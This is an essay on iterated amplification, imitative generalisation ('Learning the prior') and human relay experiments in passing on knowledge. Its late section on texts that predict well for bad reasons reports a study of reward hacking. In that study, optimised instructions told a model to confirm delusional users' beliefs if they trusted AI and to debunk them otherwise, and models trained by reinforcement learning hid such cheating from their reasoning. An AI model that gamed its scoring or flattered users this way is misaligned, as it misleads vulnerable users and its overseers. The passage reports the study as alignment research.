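Christiano replied that he didn't expect to use a mechanism like the one Saunders had described. As with implicature, he would add the failure to a dataset of experience and trust whatever mechanism makes decisions from it. Alternatively, the tree could decide how to update a small summary of its experience. He wanted the tree, given unlimited computation, to make fewer errors than a system trained by reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error, rather than make the same errors and correct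 them in the same way.

If the tree makes each decision from all the evidence, it has no old rule to repair, so it doesn't need to find which worker caused the last mistake. The returned translation becomes one more piece of evidence. But the mechanism then has to determine how that evidence applies to a new sentence. Suppose the dataset contains Dai's sentence about the undisciplined children, with the tense for habits, and the next request is the sentence about yesterday's photograph. The two sentences share ten consecutive words. A mechanism that looked for the most similar wording would copy the tense from the first sentence and get the second one wrong. To avoid this, it has to give "at a time" more weight than all ten shared words, which is the kind of thing the perceptron's weights recorded after two examples.

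Saunders pointed out that consulting the dataset could also take too much work. In the simplest version, every worker looks at all the stored experience before every decision. With 10,000 returned translations and 133,000 judgements per sentence, that comes to 1.33 billion readings, more than Christiano's entire example budget. A summary would take much less work to consult, but someone has to decide what goes into it and which decisions it should affect, which brings back the credit assignment problem.

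Saunders compared the choice to one in machine learning. Some methods keep all their training data and use it for each new case, while others compress the data into a fixed set of numbers. Engineers usually choose the second kind for large datasets. He wanted the tree to do something similar by deciding in advance which pieces of text could influence each decision, then revising those pieces after feedback. The pieces would be sentences that people could read, unlike a network's weights. Current AI agents that revise their own notes after feedback do much the same.

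Where the mechanism comes from is still an open question. An ordinary learning system finds one by searching through possible weights for a set that performs well. Dai and Saunders wondered whether a tree could do the same by trying different ways of dividing a task and keeping whichever scored best. Christiano had warned about this search, calling it a "scary business". A method that scores well may do so for reasons that nobody has checked.

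Chen and colleagues propose an alternative to TextGrad that depends partly on such a search. Each component has its own critic, which suggests improvements until it has none left, so the system doesn't send long criticism backward. The system then makes small edits to each component's instructions to serve the overall goal, and keeps only those that don't lower its score on a set of test questions. Chen and colleagues found that this outperformed TextGrad, especially in longer chains. Because the method tests changes instead of tracing errors through the whole chain, a better score doesn't show why an edit helped.

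To show why some trial and error was unavoidable, Christiano imagined a black box containing a random circuit of 20 logic gates, which people can study only by choosing inputs and observing outputs. At some point, they can only guess a circuit and check it. Even if they knew the wiring and each gate could be only one of two kinds, there would be about a million possible circuits. He wanted to keep this kind of search to a minimum and treat its results with care. The main danger he saw was that a rule found this way might itself choose actions for their consequences, and so pursue a goal nobody intended. He thought any such rule would need some internal structure, which gave him some hope that a tree could detect it.

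Dai asked why the search should happen inside the tree when the overseer could train ordinary models on the available data and give the next round of workers access to them. Christiano agreed that this might happen, though he thought there were more natural ways to combine such models with the tree. But he added that the tree would probably still have to reproduce or verify most of a model's implicit reasoning, because otherwise the overseer couldn't supervise the model. Workers could then use a model trained on French without learning French themselves, but they would have to confirm that its rules were safe, including any whose success they couldn't explain.

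## The cost of training a neural network by hand

The perceptron needed 38 calls to learn one distinction between two French tenses. A network that translates whole sentences also learns by small corrections to its weights, so a tree of workers could train one in the same way. The work involved can be estimated from the published training time of one early translation network.

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, and tested it on translation. The smaller of its two models has about 65 million weights. For French, the model was trained on 36 million sentences, in batches of about 25,000 tokens in each language, and its weights were adjusted after every batch. The 100,000 adjustments took 12 hours on eight graphics chips.

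Vaswani and colleagues put the total at 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations. They didn't count the operations but multiplied the training time by the number of chips and by the estimated speed of each:

43,200 seconds × 8 × 9.5 × 10¹² per second ≈ 3.3 × 10¹⁸

Counting the operations directly gives a lower figure than the published one. Using a weight on one token takes a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the weight takes roughly four more operations. If each batch has 25,000 tokens, training 65 million weights for 100,000 batches takes 6 × 65 million × 25,000 × 100,000 operations, or about 10¹⁸. The published figure may therefore be three times too high, which makes little difference to what follows.

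### A trillion years of arithmetic

If a person needs ten seconds for each operation, the whole run would take 3.3 × 10¹⁹ seconds, or about a trillion years. The 1,400 mathematicians in Dneprov's stadium would need 750 million years.

These figures assume that people work around the clock. At 2,000 working hours a year, a trillion years becomes 4.6 trillion. Ten seconds per operation is also optimistic, because the chips worked with numbers of about seven digits, and most people need several minutes to multiply two of those. The estimate also leaves out mistakes, the work of checking for them, and the work of getting the right two numbers to each worker. The perceptron's update took about five calls for every three arithmetic operations, and at that rate the round-the-clock total rises to 1.7 trillion years.

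Adding workers helps only up to a point. Each adjustment starts from the weights that the previous one produced, so the 100,000 adjustments have to happen in order. Within each one, the calculation goes up through the network's layers and the correction comes back down. If each adjustment involves a chain of 3,000 operations that each depend on the one before, the run contains 300 million operations in sequence, which take 95 years at ten seconds each. With more than about 11 billion workers, some would always be waiting.

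### A language model as the worker

Now suppose that the worker is a language model with 100 billion weights. Assume that it uses every weight for every token, with one multiplication and one addition each, and that a step takes 100 tokens, enough to read an instruction and two numbers and write down the result. One emulated operation then takes

2 × 10¹¹ × 100 = 2 × 10¹³

real ones, and the whole training run takes 6.6 × 10³¹. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Twenty million of them, roughly the computing power of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, would need about 105 years to do what eight older chips did in 12 hours.

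The research group Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. If it kept tripling every year, the stock five years later could finish the job in about five months. The result would be a French translator that scored below the best systems of 2017. The tripling may not last, since by Epoch AI's count the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023.

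### Cheaper ways to do it

Multiplying two numbers doesn't require 100 billion weights, and a model with 100 million would cut the computation by a factor of a thousand, if it could do the arithmetic reliably. Giving the worker more to do in each step can also reduce the computation, but by at most a factor of 100, because the worker has to read two new numbers for every multiplication followed by an addition. Even at one token per number, with no tokens spent on instructions or replies, the 100-billion-weight model would need 2 × 10¹¹ real operations for each emulated one.

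Caching responses saves far more. Most of the multiplication in training can use numbers with only 256 possible values. That gives 65,536 pairs to multiply, and at ten seconds each, one person could fill in the whole table in 182 hours. Addition needs more precision, but adding digit by digit takes only 200 saved responses, one for each pair of digits with or without a carry. Once these responses are saved, the software that manages the cache can look up every answer without anyone making another decision, so it is then an ordinary computer that multiplies slowly.

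The workers could also call ordinary software from the start, as Ought's H, who sits at a computer, presumably would. The table shows the work that remains for the workers, in addition to the 12 hours that the software takes:

| What one worker does in a step | Steps | People, at ten seconds a step | Language model, at 100 tokens a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One arithmetic operation | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | A trillion years | 6.6 × 10³¹ operations |
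| Starts one adjustment of all the weights | 100,000 | 12 days | 2 × 10¹⁸ operations |
| Starts a thousand adjustments | 100 | 17 minutes | 2 × 10¹⁵ operations |

If the worker makes one model call per adjustment, it uses less computation than the training it supervises. It can track the error, change the size of the adjustments and decide when to stop. But it no longer sees how the network reaches its answers, and the tree has again learned a list of 65 million numbers.

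The workers could also do less work by reading the sentences instead of imitating the network. At one minute per sentence, people would need 600,000 hours, or 300 working years, to read all 36 million. A language model using 1,000 tokens per sentence would need 7.2 × 10²¹ operations, which a single H100 at full speed could finish in 83 days. However, gradient descent has a rule for changing the weights after each batch, and nobody has an equally reliable rule for what to write down after reading a sentence.

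### Why nobody runs the whole tree

Christiano wouldn't treat a trillion years as an objection, because with distillation nobody has to run the whole tree. One of the toy problems Christiano and colleagues used shows how this works. The model, X, is given a shuffle of 64 items and must work out where an item ends up after k repetitions. The expert, H, splits 32 repetitions into 16 and another 16, and so on down to single shuffles, which it can look up. The full tree for 32 repetitions has 63 questions.

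In training, H can answer questions about two or three repetitions by looking them up, and X learns those answers. H can then answer questions about four to seven repetitions by asking X twice, with one more look-up if the number is odd. After five doublings, X can handle any number up to 63, and no answer has taken more than three questions. The system consulted the hand-written program that played H only 7,000 times. Across the five toy problems, producing one training answer took between three and ten calls to X and to the model that imitated H. But because X trained on each answer about ten times, amplification only doubled the computation per question.

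A tree with two branches at each of 62 levels has 2⁶², or about 4.6 × 10¹⁸, questions on its bottom level, which is more than the number of operations in the French training run. Going through the tree by distillation takes 62 rounds. If each round uses a million example questions and each example takes three calls, the total is 186 million calls, plus the computation needed to train X.

Saunders pointed out that with a larger tree, either the examples people work through in full at the start have to be smaller or the system needs more rounds. But the number of rounds grows far more slowly than the tree.

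All this depends on X being able to learn the answers at every level. In principle, the doubling method also works for training a translator, since making k adjustments twice gives the weights after 2k adjustments. Seventeen doublings are enough to cover all 100,000 adjustments. In the last round, though, X would have to predict immediately what 12 hours of training would do to a given set of weights. Nobody knows a shortcut for that, and finding one looks much harder than learning French. The tree could do the calculation, but distillation would stop working a few levels up.

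### Subtasks that are harder than the task

Christiano writes under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* that learning all the subtasks must not be much harder than learning the task itself. X has to answer every kind of question that comes up in the tree, so its training must cover them all. Christiano and colleagues add that the mix of questions determines how the model divides its capacity. A translator trained this way would use some of its 65 million weights to answer questions about idioms and grammar that a directly trained translator never has to answer.

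Translation by way of linguistics seemed to Dai to break this requirement, because in 2018 linguistics looked harder for a model to learn than translation. Dai worried that the tree might not be competitive, since the most valuable abilities at any moment are those that machine learning has only just become able to learn. If the tree can learn one of these only by using another ability that becomes learnable three years later, it will be three years behind anyone who trains a model on the first ability directly, even if the tree can do everything in principle.

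Christiano thought his proposal would be mostly trivial without this restriction, because the workers in an unlimited tree could do whatever work people might do to build a safe AI, and then leave the decision to that AI.

Language models have since learned to analyse sentences too, but they did so through ordinary training, so their success doesn't show that a tree of workers can match the next ability that ordinary training produces.

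Dai's other example, predicting a property of a molecule using quantum mechanics, has held up better. An exact calculation for water assigns a number to every arrangement of its ten electrons among the available places, and with 50 places there are about 10 billion arrangements. A tree can make each arrangement a separate question, but X would have to learn to answer with those numbers, even if the original question was only about, say, a boiling point. If the overseer doesn't know quantum mechanics, the subtask is to invent it, which is even harder. Dai concluded that people can't always give the model a worked example to imitate, which seems to leave only training on the final answers.

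Christiano agreed that the full tree could solve the problem by simulation and that many of its branches would get stuck once distillation was introduced. He wanted the tree to look instead for the regularity that an ordinary learning system would use.

Boiling points are a simple example. Propane, butane, pentane and hexane are chains of three, four, five and six carbon atoms, and they boil at about −42, −1, 36 and 69 °C. The gaps are 41, 37 and 33 degrees, shrinking by 4 each time. If the next gap is 29, heptane, with seven carbon atoms, should boil at 98 °C, and it does. A worker can find this pattern in a short table without any physics. However, the pattern predicts 123 °C for octane, which boils at about 126 °C, and it doesn't apply to branched molecules. A neural network trained on thousands of molecules would find better patterns, but possibly none that anyone could write as a rule.

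Christiano expected that some of these structures would be opaque and happen to predict well. He said someone would then have to argue that it is safe to use a rule that works without any internal structure. He compared this to an assistant who notices that two things occur together but can't find out why. If the assistant is doing their best for the user, acting on the pattern is reasonable, even though doing so will sometimes have bad results.

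This answer assumes that the system can notice certain things. For example, Christiano says that if the system's plan scores well because it kills a person, the system should be able to see that the plan involves killing. He admitted that the system won't always notice, since an unlucky fact about the world could make a harmful plan look good without giving any clue to the harm. He left such cases outside the problem he was working on. A well-meaning human assistant would face them too, and he saw no way to avoid them without making the system less competitive.

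### Training a model on the side

If the tree will rely on opaque regularities anyway, it may not need to look for them itself. Dai had suggested that the overseer train auxiliary models for the workers to consult, in this case on measured properties of molecules. Dai thought it inelegant to search for opaque rules inside meta-execution and worry about their safety there, then face the same worry when distillation produces another opaque model. Christiano agreed that the final scheme probably wouldn't do this work in both meta-execution and distillation.

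For French, this is the option from the table that takes little work. Training the auxiliary translator takes 12 hours, after which a worker can get a translation with a single call. The remaining work is verifying the model's reasoning, as Christiano thought the tree would have to.

Redoing the arithmetic would be a poor way to verify the model's reasoning. Translating a sentence of about 25 tokens takes the small Transformer roughly 2 × 65 million × 25, or 3.25 billion, operations. At ten seconds each, that is about 1,000 years of work, and it would confirm only that the chips had multiplied correctly. The workers need to know which regularities the model relies on and when they fail. They could test the boiling-point rule on octane and find that it was three degrees off, but somebody would have to discover a translator's rules before the workers could test them.

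Auxiliary models therefore avoid the difficulty of learning quantum mechanics or linguistics step by step, but supervision then depends on interpreting a trained network. If researchers could interpret any network well, they would have much less need for the tree.

### Why not use a computer?

Christiano had given Dai two reasons not to simply run the algorithm on a computer: amplification with distillation can speed up an exponentially slow algorithm, and people can express more than hand-written rules can.

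Neither the speed of gradient descent nor what workers can express is a reason to train a translator by hand. Gradient descent finished in 12 hours, so it isn't exponentially slow. Workers who multiply numbers express nothing beyond what a chip can, and they don't use anything they know about French.

The answer about speed applies to a different kind of algorithm, such as one that answers a question by searching through 2⁶² possibilities. Dai asked why distillation should be used to approximate such an algorithm, when many hard problems have their own approximation methods. Christiano said he would be happy with any other method that could compete with systems trained by reinforcement learning, but he knew of none. Such a method would have to use the power of the learning algorithm it was competing with, as distillation does, and he doubted that the form of the slow algorithm would suggest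 one. The slow algorithm had not been found either. He said he would be much more supportive of MIRI, Yudkowsky's research institute, if he thought it was making the best possible progress towards finding one.

The answer about expressiveness depends on what the workers are asked to do. Saunders thought it would often be much easier to instruct a person in ordinary language than to write a formal algorithm, though harder to verify the result. In principle a lookup table could replace either kind of worker, but the tables would be very different sizes. The multiplication table above has 65,536 rows, and every chip already contains the equivalent. A table of one person's answers to 10⁸ short messages would take 32 years to fill in at ten seconds a row, and nobody could finish one for 10³⁰ messages. A person who answers on demand only has to answer the messages that arrive.

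In 2018, only people could follow instructions of this kind reliably. A language model can now do it too, so a computer program can supply the judgement that Christiano wanted from people. A language model is a very inefficient way to multiply two numbers, since each step takes 2 × 10¹³ operations, but an H100 at full speed could still do 50 steps a second.

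## Writing down what a learner would have learned

Training a translation network by hand would take people about a trillion years, because they would have to carry out every step of the learning. In *Learning the prior*, Christiano (2020) proposes having a computer search for a text that contains what a learner would have learned. The workers would only judge how believable each candidate text is and what it implies about one example at a time.

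Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher who worked on debate, explained the idea on the podcast AXRP (2021) under a newer name, imitative generalisation. Two AI debaters might disagree about whether to solve a physics problem by working out the forces or by using conservation of energy. Each can support its choice only by pointing to what tended to work on many earlier problems. To settle this, they would have to go back through all those problems, and do so again for each similar question. Imitative generalisation goes through the data once and produces something that workers can consult afterwards.

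### Scoring a text

Let D be a set of examples with known answers, each a pair (x, y), and let D* be a set of unanswered questions. In Christiano's example, D contains forecasts from the last few years and D* contains questions about the coming years. The usual approach is to train a neural network on D and use it on D*. Many rules may fit D, and which one the network learns depends on technical details, such as which is easiest to reach by small adjustments.

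In Barnes's example, D contains pictures of dogs, and every husky in it is standing on snow. A network trained on D may learn to call any snowy picture a husky, and then fail on a husky standing on grass. The rule that a husky is a big, fluffy, wolf-like dog fits D just as perfectly, and someone who knew about dogs but had never heard of huskies would find it more sensible. Christiano wants the system to choose between rules as that person would.

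If D were small, the person could study all of it and then answer questions from D*. They could even answer just a random sample, and a model could learn to imitate them and do the rest. But D may contain billions of examples. Christiano therefore introduces Z, a few pages of background material such as rules, assumptions and estimates, and looks for the Z with the highest score:

score(Z) = log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z)

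Prior(Z) is how probable people think Z is before they see any of D. P(y | x, Z) is the probability a person would give to answer y for question x if they assumed Z was true. The Σ adds up the logarithms of these probabilities for every pair in D. A text therefore scores well if people find it believable and if assuming it helps them predict the known answers. *Notes on Learning the Prior* derives the formula from Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise probabilities given evidence. If the examples are independent, the best-scoring text is the one people would consider most probable if they could take in all of D.

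People can't go through all of D again for every candidate text, so a model, f, learns to imitate their predictions, and the score uses f(y | x, Z) in place of P. During the search, f trains on the current text and on questions from both D and D*. Another model can learn to imitate people's judgements of plausibility, perhaps from comparisons, since people may find it easier to say how much more likely one text is than another. Once the search has found the best text, Z*, f uses it to answer the questions in D*.

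Unlike workers who carry out gradient descent by hand, the workers here take no part in the search, but they have to understand what it finds. Dai had asked why the search for rules should happen inside the tree at all. Here it doesn't have to, because it can run on ordinary chips. Nobody has to work out which worker caused a mistake either, because a text that leads people to wrong predictions gets a lower score.

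### Two rules for a French tense

Suppose that D consists of sentences containing "couldn't" from a collection of school reports, with the French tense that a translator chose for each. The search is comparing two short texts:

- Text A: use the tense for habits if the sentence describes something that kept happening.
- Text B: use the tense for habits if the sentence mentions children.

People who know no French but know something about languages give A a probability of 1 in 100 and B a probability of 1 in 100,000. But in these reports, nearly everything that children couldn't do was a habit and nearly everything else was a single event, so B predicts the translator's choices very well. A is harder to apply, because readers can't always tell whether something kept happening. Say that people who assume A give the right tense a probability of 0.8 for each sentence, and people who assume B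 give it 0.95. With logarithms to base 10, the scores are:

| | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| Log of the prior | −2 | −5 |
| Log of the probability of each right answer | −0.097 | −0.022 |
| Score with 20 sentences | −3.9 | −5.4 |
| Score with 100 sentences | −11.7 | −7.2 |

The score closer to zero is higher. With 20 sentences, A wins because it is more believable. B gains about 0.075 on A with every sentence, so B is ahead from the 41st sentence on. The system would then choose the wrong tense in the sentence about the children who couldn't sit still for yesterday's photograph.

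A text's prior plausibility counts once and its fit counts for every example, so with a billion examples the prior decides the result only when two texts fit almost equally well, as in the husky example. The remedy for French is a version of A with clear advice on recognising habits, if the search can find it. This version makes more claims, so people might give it a prior of only 1 in 10,000. But if it let them predict as well as B does, it would score −6.2 with 100 sentences and beat both A and B.

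### Reading a library through a tree

A few pages can't describe a whole language, and Christiano points out that someone who has just read them won't do as well as someone who has spent years practising on D. To address this, he lets Z be as long as a library and has a tree of workers consult it, or has two AI systems debate it. The model f then learns to imitate the tree's answers instead of one person's.

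Z might be trillions of words long, too long to write out, but another model could supply any part on request, such as the word in a given position. Christiano doubted that this would work with ordinary running text. He preferred a branching structure, like messages with pointers, in which the model has to unpack only one step at a time.

Workers can predict an answer from only the relevant pages of Z, but to estimate Prior(Z) they have to judge all of Z. *Notes on Learning the Prior* treats this as probably the bigger obstacle. If Z makes 1,000 independent statements and people are 99% sure of each, the probability that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If the statements are either all true or all false, the probability is 99%. The workers therefore have to judge how the statements depend on one another, though each worker can look at only a few at once.

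A four-sided die shows how this can go wrong. Any two of the statements "it is 1 or 2", "it is 1 or 3" and "it is 1 or 4" are both true with probability 1/4, and all three are true together with the same probability. If the last statement is changed to "it is 2 or 3", any two are still both true with probability 1/4, but all three can never be true together. Workers who saw only pairs couldn't tell a believable library from an impossible one, and a dishonest debater could exploit this. Geoffrey Irving, one of the researchers who developed debate, hoped that groups of some fixed size would usually carry enough information. He and Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, agreed that someone would first have to understand when they don't.

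### Knowledge with no readable form

AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts protein shapes, contains a lot of knowledge that nobody has put into words. Barnes thought that representing this knowledge as text would be "horribly inefficient" and that people would have no idea what was going on.

The very short text "copy the output of this neural network" would predict just as well. People can follow that instruction, but they have no particular reason to trust the network on D*, so the original problem would remain. Barnes wanted people's prior to count against such a text. If the network contained any structure that people could understand, a text that described the structure should then beat the instruction to copy the network. She thought this might be doable but found it confusing, because nobody knew how to represent the structure.

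She described one possibility in which Z is a neural network with labels on its parts. For dogs, the labels might mark detectors for fur and pointed ears. The search adjusts the weights and labels together, and people use the labelled network to make predictions. If the part labelled "pointed ears" responds to boats, people who rely on it will make mistakes and the score will fall. If the husky detector takes its input only from a snow detector, people can see that something is wrong and give Z a low prior.

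Christiano's view shifted the same way in later comments under his post. He had originally imagined Z as much bigger than a neural network, with a model supplying its contents. He later came to expect that Z would be about the size of the network's weights and would have to look a lot like them to compete with ordinary training. He also worried that this might just restate the original problem. According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Irving reached a similar conclusion in 2022.

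At one second per weight, a person would need nine working years to see all the weights of the small Transformer. Christiano assumed for the time being that people had plenty of time to study Z. He expected that bringing back the time limit would be straightforward if they could understand Z at all. But that assumption sets aside the time limit that makes learning hard for short-lived workers. It also makes the proposal similar to interpretability research, which tries to work out what trained networks have learned. *Notes on Learning the Prior* expresses uncertainty about whether to continue with the idea or study the networks directly.

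### Searching through texts

Gradient descent can't adjust a text directly, because words don't change by tiny amounts. With a 10,000-word vocabulary, a 500-word page has about five million possible single-word changes, most of which produce nonsense. Christiano listed this difficulty among the proposal's main problems. Finding Z might be much harder than training a network on D, and f has to learn what people would predict under different assumptions as well as what they would predict.

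He suggested letting people guide the search. They would write candidate texts or revise the current one, and a model would learn to imitate them. Such a model can represent each text as a compact list of numbers, which gradient descent can adjust. He was fairly optimistic that researchers could solve problems of this kind unless they turned out to be impossible, but he didn't claim to have a convincing case that the whole approach was feasible. On AXRP the following year, Barnes said she didn't think they had anything in mind that seemed likely to work.

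Language models can now propose the revisions. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) compared two ways of improving a model with 30 billion weights. One used reinforcement learning to change the weights, and the other kept the weights fixed while a stronger model revised the written instructions. After each batch of attempts, the stronger model received the instructions, the answers and their scores, and proposed a revision. The system kept the revision as a candidate if it raised the average score on the same batch.

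Reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many runs of the smaller model before its score levelled off, but it reached higher scores. Biddulph reports in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, a post on an earlier version of the work, that no instructions matched reinforcement learning in two of the three tasks. Some of what the weights had learned may be hard to put into words. But part of the gap arose because the search missed better instructions, since the instructions improved when the stronger model could study answers from the model trained by reinforcement learning.

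A reader of the post saw big similarities to imitative generalisation and knew of no experiments on that proposal. An important difference is that the search had no equivalent of Prior(Z), so it kept whatever scored well. This is like ignoring the priors in the French example and choosing text B after a single sentence.

### Texts that predict well for bad reasons

Biddulph and Carroll deliberately used faulty scoring to test whether a reader could catch such a rule. In one task, simulated users asked whether a delusional idea was true. The scoring rewarded the model for agreeing with users who had trusted AI advice in the past, and for giving sensible answers to users who had been sceptical.

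After reinforcement learning, the model rarely explained in its reasoning why it treated the two groups differently. In contrast, one set of written instructions included an explicit rule to check the user's history, then confirm the suspicions of believers and debunk those of sceptics. Across the three tasks, instructions that led to frequent cheating described it more consistently than did the reasoning of models that cheated after reinforcement learning. When another model deleted the lines describing the cheating, cheating fell and performance on the intended task improved.

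The setup of the comparison somewhat favours text. Biddulph and Carroll chose tricks that a model can carry out without writing reasoning, and most of their runs explicitly asked the stronger model to look for exploits, though they found signs that text keeps its advantage without that request. Deleting the main description didn't always stop the cheating, because some remaining lines still encouraged it indirectly.

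*Prompts have evil twins* (2023) shows that strings that are gibberish to people can often replace an ordinary prompt and produce much the same behavior from a model. Biddulph's post reports no completely unreadable instructions, but nothing would steer a search that optimized only the score away from them. Christiano's scheme has some protection because f is supposed to predict what people would conclude from Z, and people keep supplying new answers as Z changes. If a gibberish Z made f predict the labels well, people would learn nothing from reading it, and their answers would correct f.

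Charlie Steiner, commenting on *Learning the prior*, asked what would stop f from storing facts about the data internally, where nobody could read them. Christiano replied that this would not help f, because training rewards f for matching people's predictions, not for being right about D.

Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, worried about rare failures. Suppose f trains on N human answers and then answers 10N more questions, with a 1 in 10N chance of a disastrous answer each time. It has about a 10% chance of giving at least one disastrous answer during training and a 63% chance afterwards. Christiano agreed that the method controls only average quality and that preventing rare disasters would take other techniques. But he argued that without something like Z, people wouldn't know enough to recognise a bad answer.

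The highest-scoring text can also leave out what a supervisor needs. Every extra statement makes Z a little less probable, so a true statement that doesn't help predict the labels lowers the score. If D records only which tense the translator chose, the highest-scoring text will explain tenses and include nothing about whether a sentence is insulting.

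## Relays of people who pass on notes

In *Learning the prior*, a computer searches for the text that later workers will consult. More often, people write such texts for whoever takes over. Researchers have tested how well this works by having a series of strangers work on a task, each starting with little more than what the previous person left behind.

### Ten minutes per programmer

From September to November 2018, Ought ran a relay for programmers. A player spent ten minutes on a mathematical puzzle, writing notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. Then someone who had seen none of this work took over. This is the chain from Ought's taxonomy, with unfinished code passed on as well as notes. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website that checks answers automatically. One of the simpler ones is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers.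 Ought expected a player working alone to need between 20 and 90 minutes per puzzle.

The 103 volunteers started 40 puzzles, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four. Even at 90 minutes a puzzle, one person could have solved 32 in that time. This comparison is rough. Only 25 of the relays had more than five players, so others may have stopped before a single programmer would have finished. The organisers didn't rigorously compare relays with solo work, and they thought players might get better at handing over with practice.

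Players spent much of their time reading notes. One player remembered taking over ten-page documents that listed everything earlier players had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, reading took the whole turn. The same player made the most progress when the notes described a self-contained task. For example, one puzzle needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which the player could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the puzzle. Players also began to label and cross out notes so that their successors would know what to skip, and some spent their turns tidying up the notes.

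The longest relay had 41 players, who worked for almost seven hours in total. Their program had to track which digits a number contained, but one line wrongly marked the first digit as missing. Each player had only ten minutes to understand a large program and find the bad line, so the players passed on the error along with their progress, and it was still there when the last one finished.

All the players could already program, and each could see the whole puzzle. The relay therefore tested whether people can divide a task into short turns, which is easier than learning a skill none of them has.

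### Rules that fit in a message

Short turns worked much better in an experiment with video games. In *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021) organised 80 people into ten chains of eight. Each person played ten simple games, with two lives per game. Hardly any of them had seen the games before, in which coloured blocks stood for things like monsters, keys and doors. Afterwards, each player could edit the message they had received and pass it on to the next player, whose results affected the sender's pay. A typical session took about 50 minutes, or five minutes per game.

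The first players in the chains won almost 20 levels across the ten games, and each later generation won about 1.5 more. Tessler and colleagues compared the chains with people who had played the same games alone with unlimited lives. In most games, the average chain got as far as the average solo player, in roughly the same number of lives. The two groups also tended to find the same games slow to learn. Changing the player every two lives seems to have hindered progress very little. The comparison isn't exact, because the solo players came from another experiment and restarted from the last level they had reached, while every new player in a chain had to start from the first level.

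The typical message grew from two sentences to six. Players did better after receiving specific statements about how the game worked or what to do in it. Longer messages didn't help in themselves, and neither did sentences in which the writer admitted not knowing something. A language model sorted the sentences into these categories, and its labels matched those of human judges only 78.5% of the time, so the details are approximate.

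Sometimes a player beat an entire game and the next one failed on its first level. The player after that could often beat the whole game again, because the good message had survived. But results varied widely from one player to the next in some games, and Tessler and colleagues attributed this to differences in skill, especially where a game required fast use of the keyboard. Written advice, such as one player's "keep calm", can't give the next player that speed.

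The rules of these games fit into a few sentences, and a player could work out many of them in two lives. Chains may do worse when a rule takes longer to discover. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) tested a relay of language models based on this experiment. The chains learned less than a single model with its full history, mostly because each note summarised an earlier summary.

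### The cost of rebuilding

Perfect notes don't solve the problem if they take a lot of work to use. In *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* (2024), Derex, Edmiston and colleagues had 570 people combine virtual materials into tools and use the tools to make totem poles that earned points. Software saved the recipe for every tool they discovered, so the record didn't depend on anyone's writing.

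In each of 53 chains, four people worked for 25 minutes each, and everyone after the first inherited the previous person's recipes. Another 59 people worked alone for up to four 25-minute sessions on separate days, keeping their own recipes between sessions. Both groups scored about the same in the first session. After 100 minutes, the returning individuals were ahead of the chains by an average of 285 points, with scores in the hundreds.

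People started each session with recipes rather than finished tools, so they had to rebuild the inherited tools before they could invent anything new. By the fourth session, returning individuals spent 3.2 minutes rebuilding, while the fourth person in a chain spent 8.7 minutes despite having fewer tools to rebuild. This is the catching-up time that limits the one-day students in Yudkowsky's thought experiment. It grew by about 1.6 minutes with each new person in a chain but hardly changed for returning individuals. If it kept growing at that rate, the 14th person in a chain would spend the whole session rebuilding, but nobody ran a chain that long, and people might find shortcuts.

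Newcomers also didn't know which combinations had failed, because the software passed on only successful recipes. Ought's programmers did record failures in their notes, but there was too much to read. People in a chain have to either repeat old mistakes or spend time reading about them.

The returning individuals benefited from rest as well as practice. Another 41 people worked alone for 50 minutes without a break. They tried fewer combinations in the second half and scored no better than the chains had by then. So part of the gap between the chains and the returning individuals probably came from fatigue and motivation rather than from memory.

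Derex and colleagues suggest that passing on finished tools instead of recipes would narrow the gap. Meta-execution can pass on results this way, since a pointer can lead to a finished object that nobody has to rebuild. But workers can't inherit practice, so a worker applying a grammar rule for the first time will be slow however well the rule is written.

### Choosing whom to copy

In *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations* (2022), Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues asked 3,450 people to put six images into a hidden order. Participants could compare two images at a time, and the images swapped places if they were in the wrong order. Participants earned more for using fewer comparisons. The first generation worked alone, and each of the next 11 could learn from demonstrations and written descriptions left by the previous one.

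Two strategies became common. One was selection sort, in which a person compares the first image with each of the others, then the second with each of those after it, and so on. This always takes 15 comparisons and always works.

Gnome sort is usually faster, but the next step depends on what has just happened, and the participant has to remember where to resume after going back. Suppose the right order is A to F and the images start as A B D C E F. The participant compares A with B, then B with D, then D with C, and swaps the last pair. C might belong even further to the left, so the participant goes back and compares it with B. B and C are in order, so the participant returns to where they left off and compares D with E and E with F, for a total of six comparisons. Over all possible starting orders, gnome sort averages about 11 comparisons and never needs more than 15.

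Few people found either method alone. Of the 150 people in the first generation, 26 used selection sort and 20 used gnome sort. What happened next depended on whether participants could see how well their possible teachers had done:

| | Scores hidden | Scores visible |
|---|---|---|
| Populations | 10 | 10 |
| Most common strategy in later generations | Selection sort, in 9 of the 10 | Gnome sort, in 8 of the 10 |
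| Average performance in generations 9 to 12 (maximum 1) | 0.43 | 0.51 |

People who worked alone averaged 0.33. Without visible scores, the method that spread was the easiest to pass on, even though it was less efficient. Gnome sort was hard to learn even from someone good at it, and about 65% of those who learned from a high scorer did not become high scorers. At that rate, each high scorer needs about three learners to produce one successor. When scores were visible, more learners went to the people who used the better method, which made this possible.

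Thompson and colleagues also gave some people four times as much practice on their own. These people did better than the populations that couldn't see scores, but worse than those that could. Each population had 15 people per generation, so it had many more chances than one person to make a rare discovery, and could then spread it. This may explain why the result differs from the totem pole experiment, in which people working alone did best. A tree with plenty of workers could also try many approaches, if it could score them reliably.

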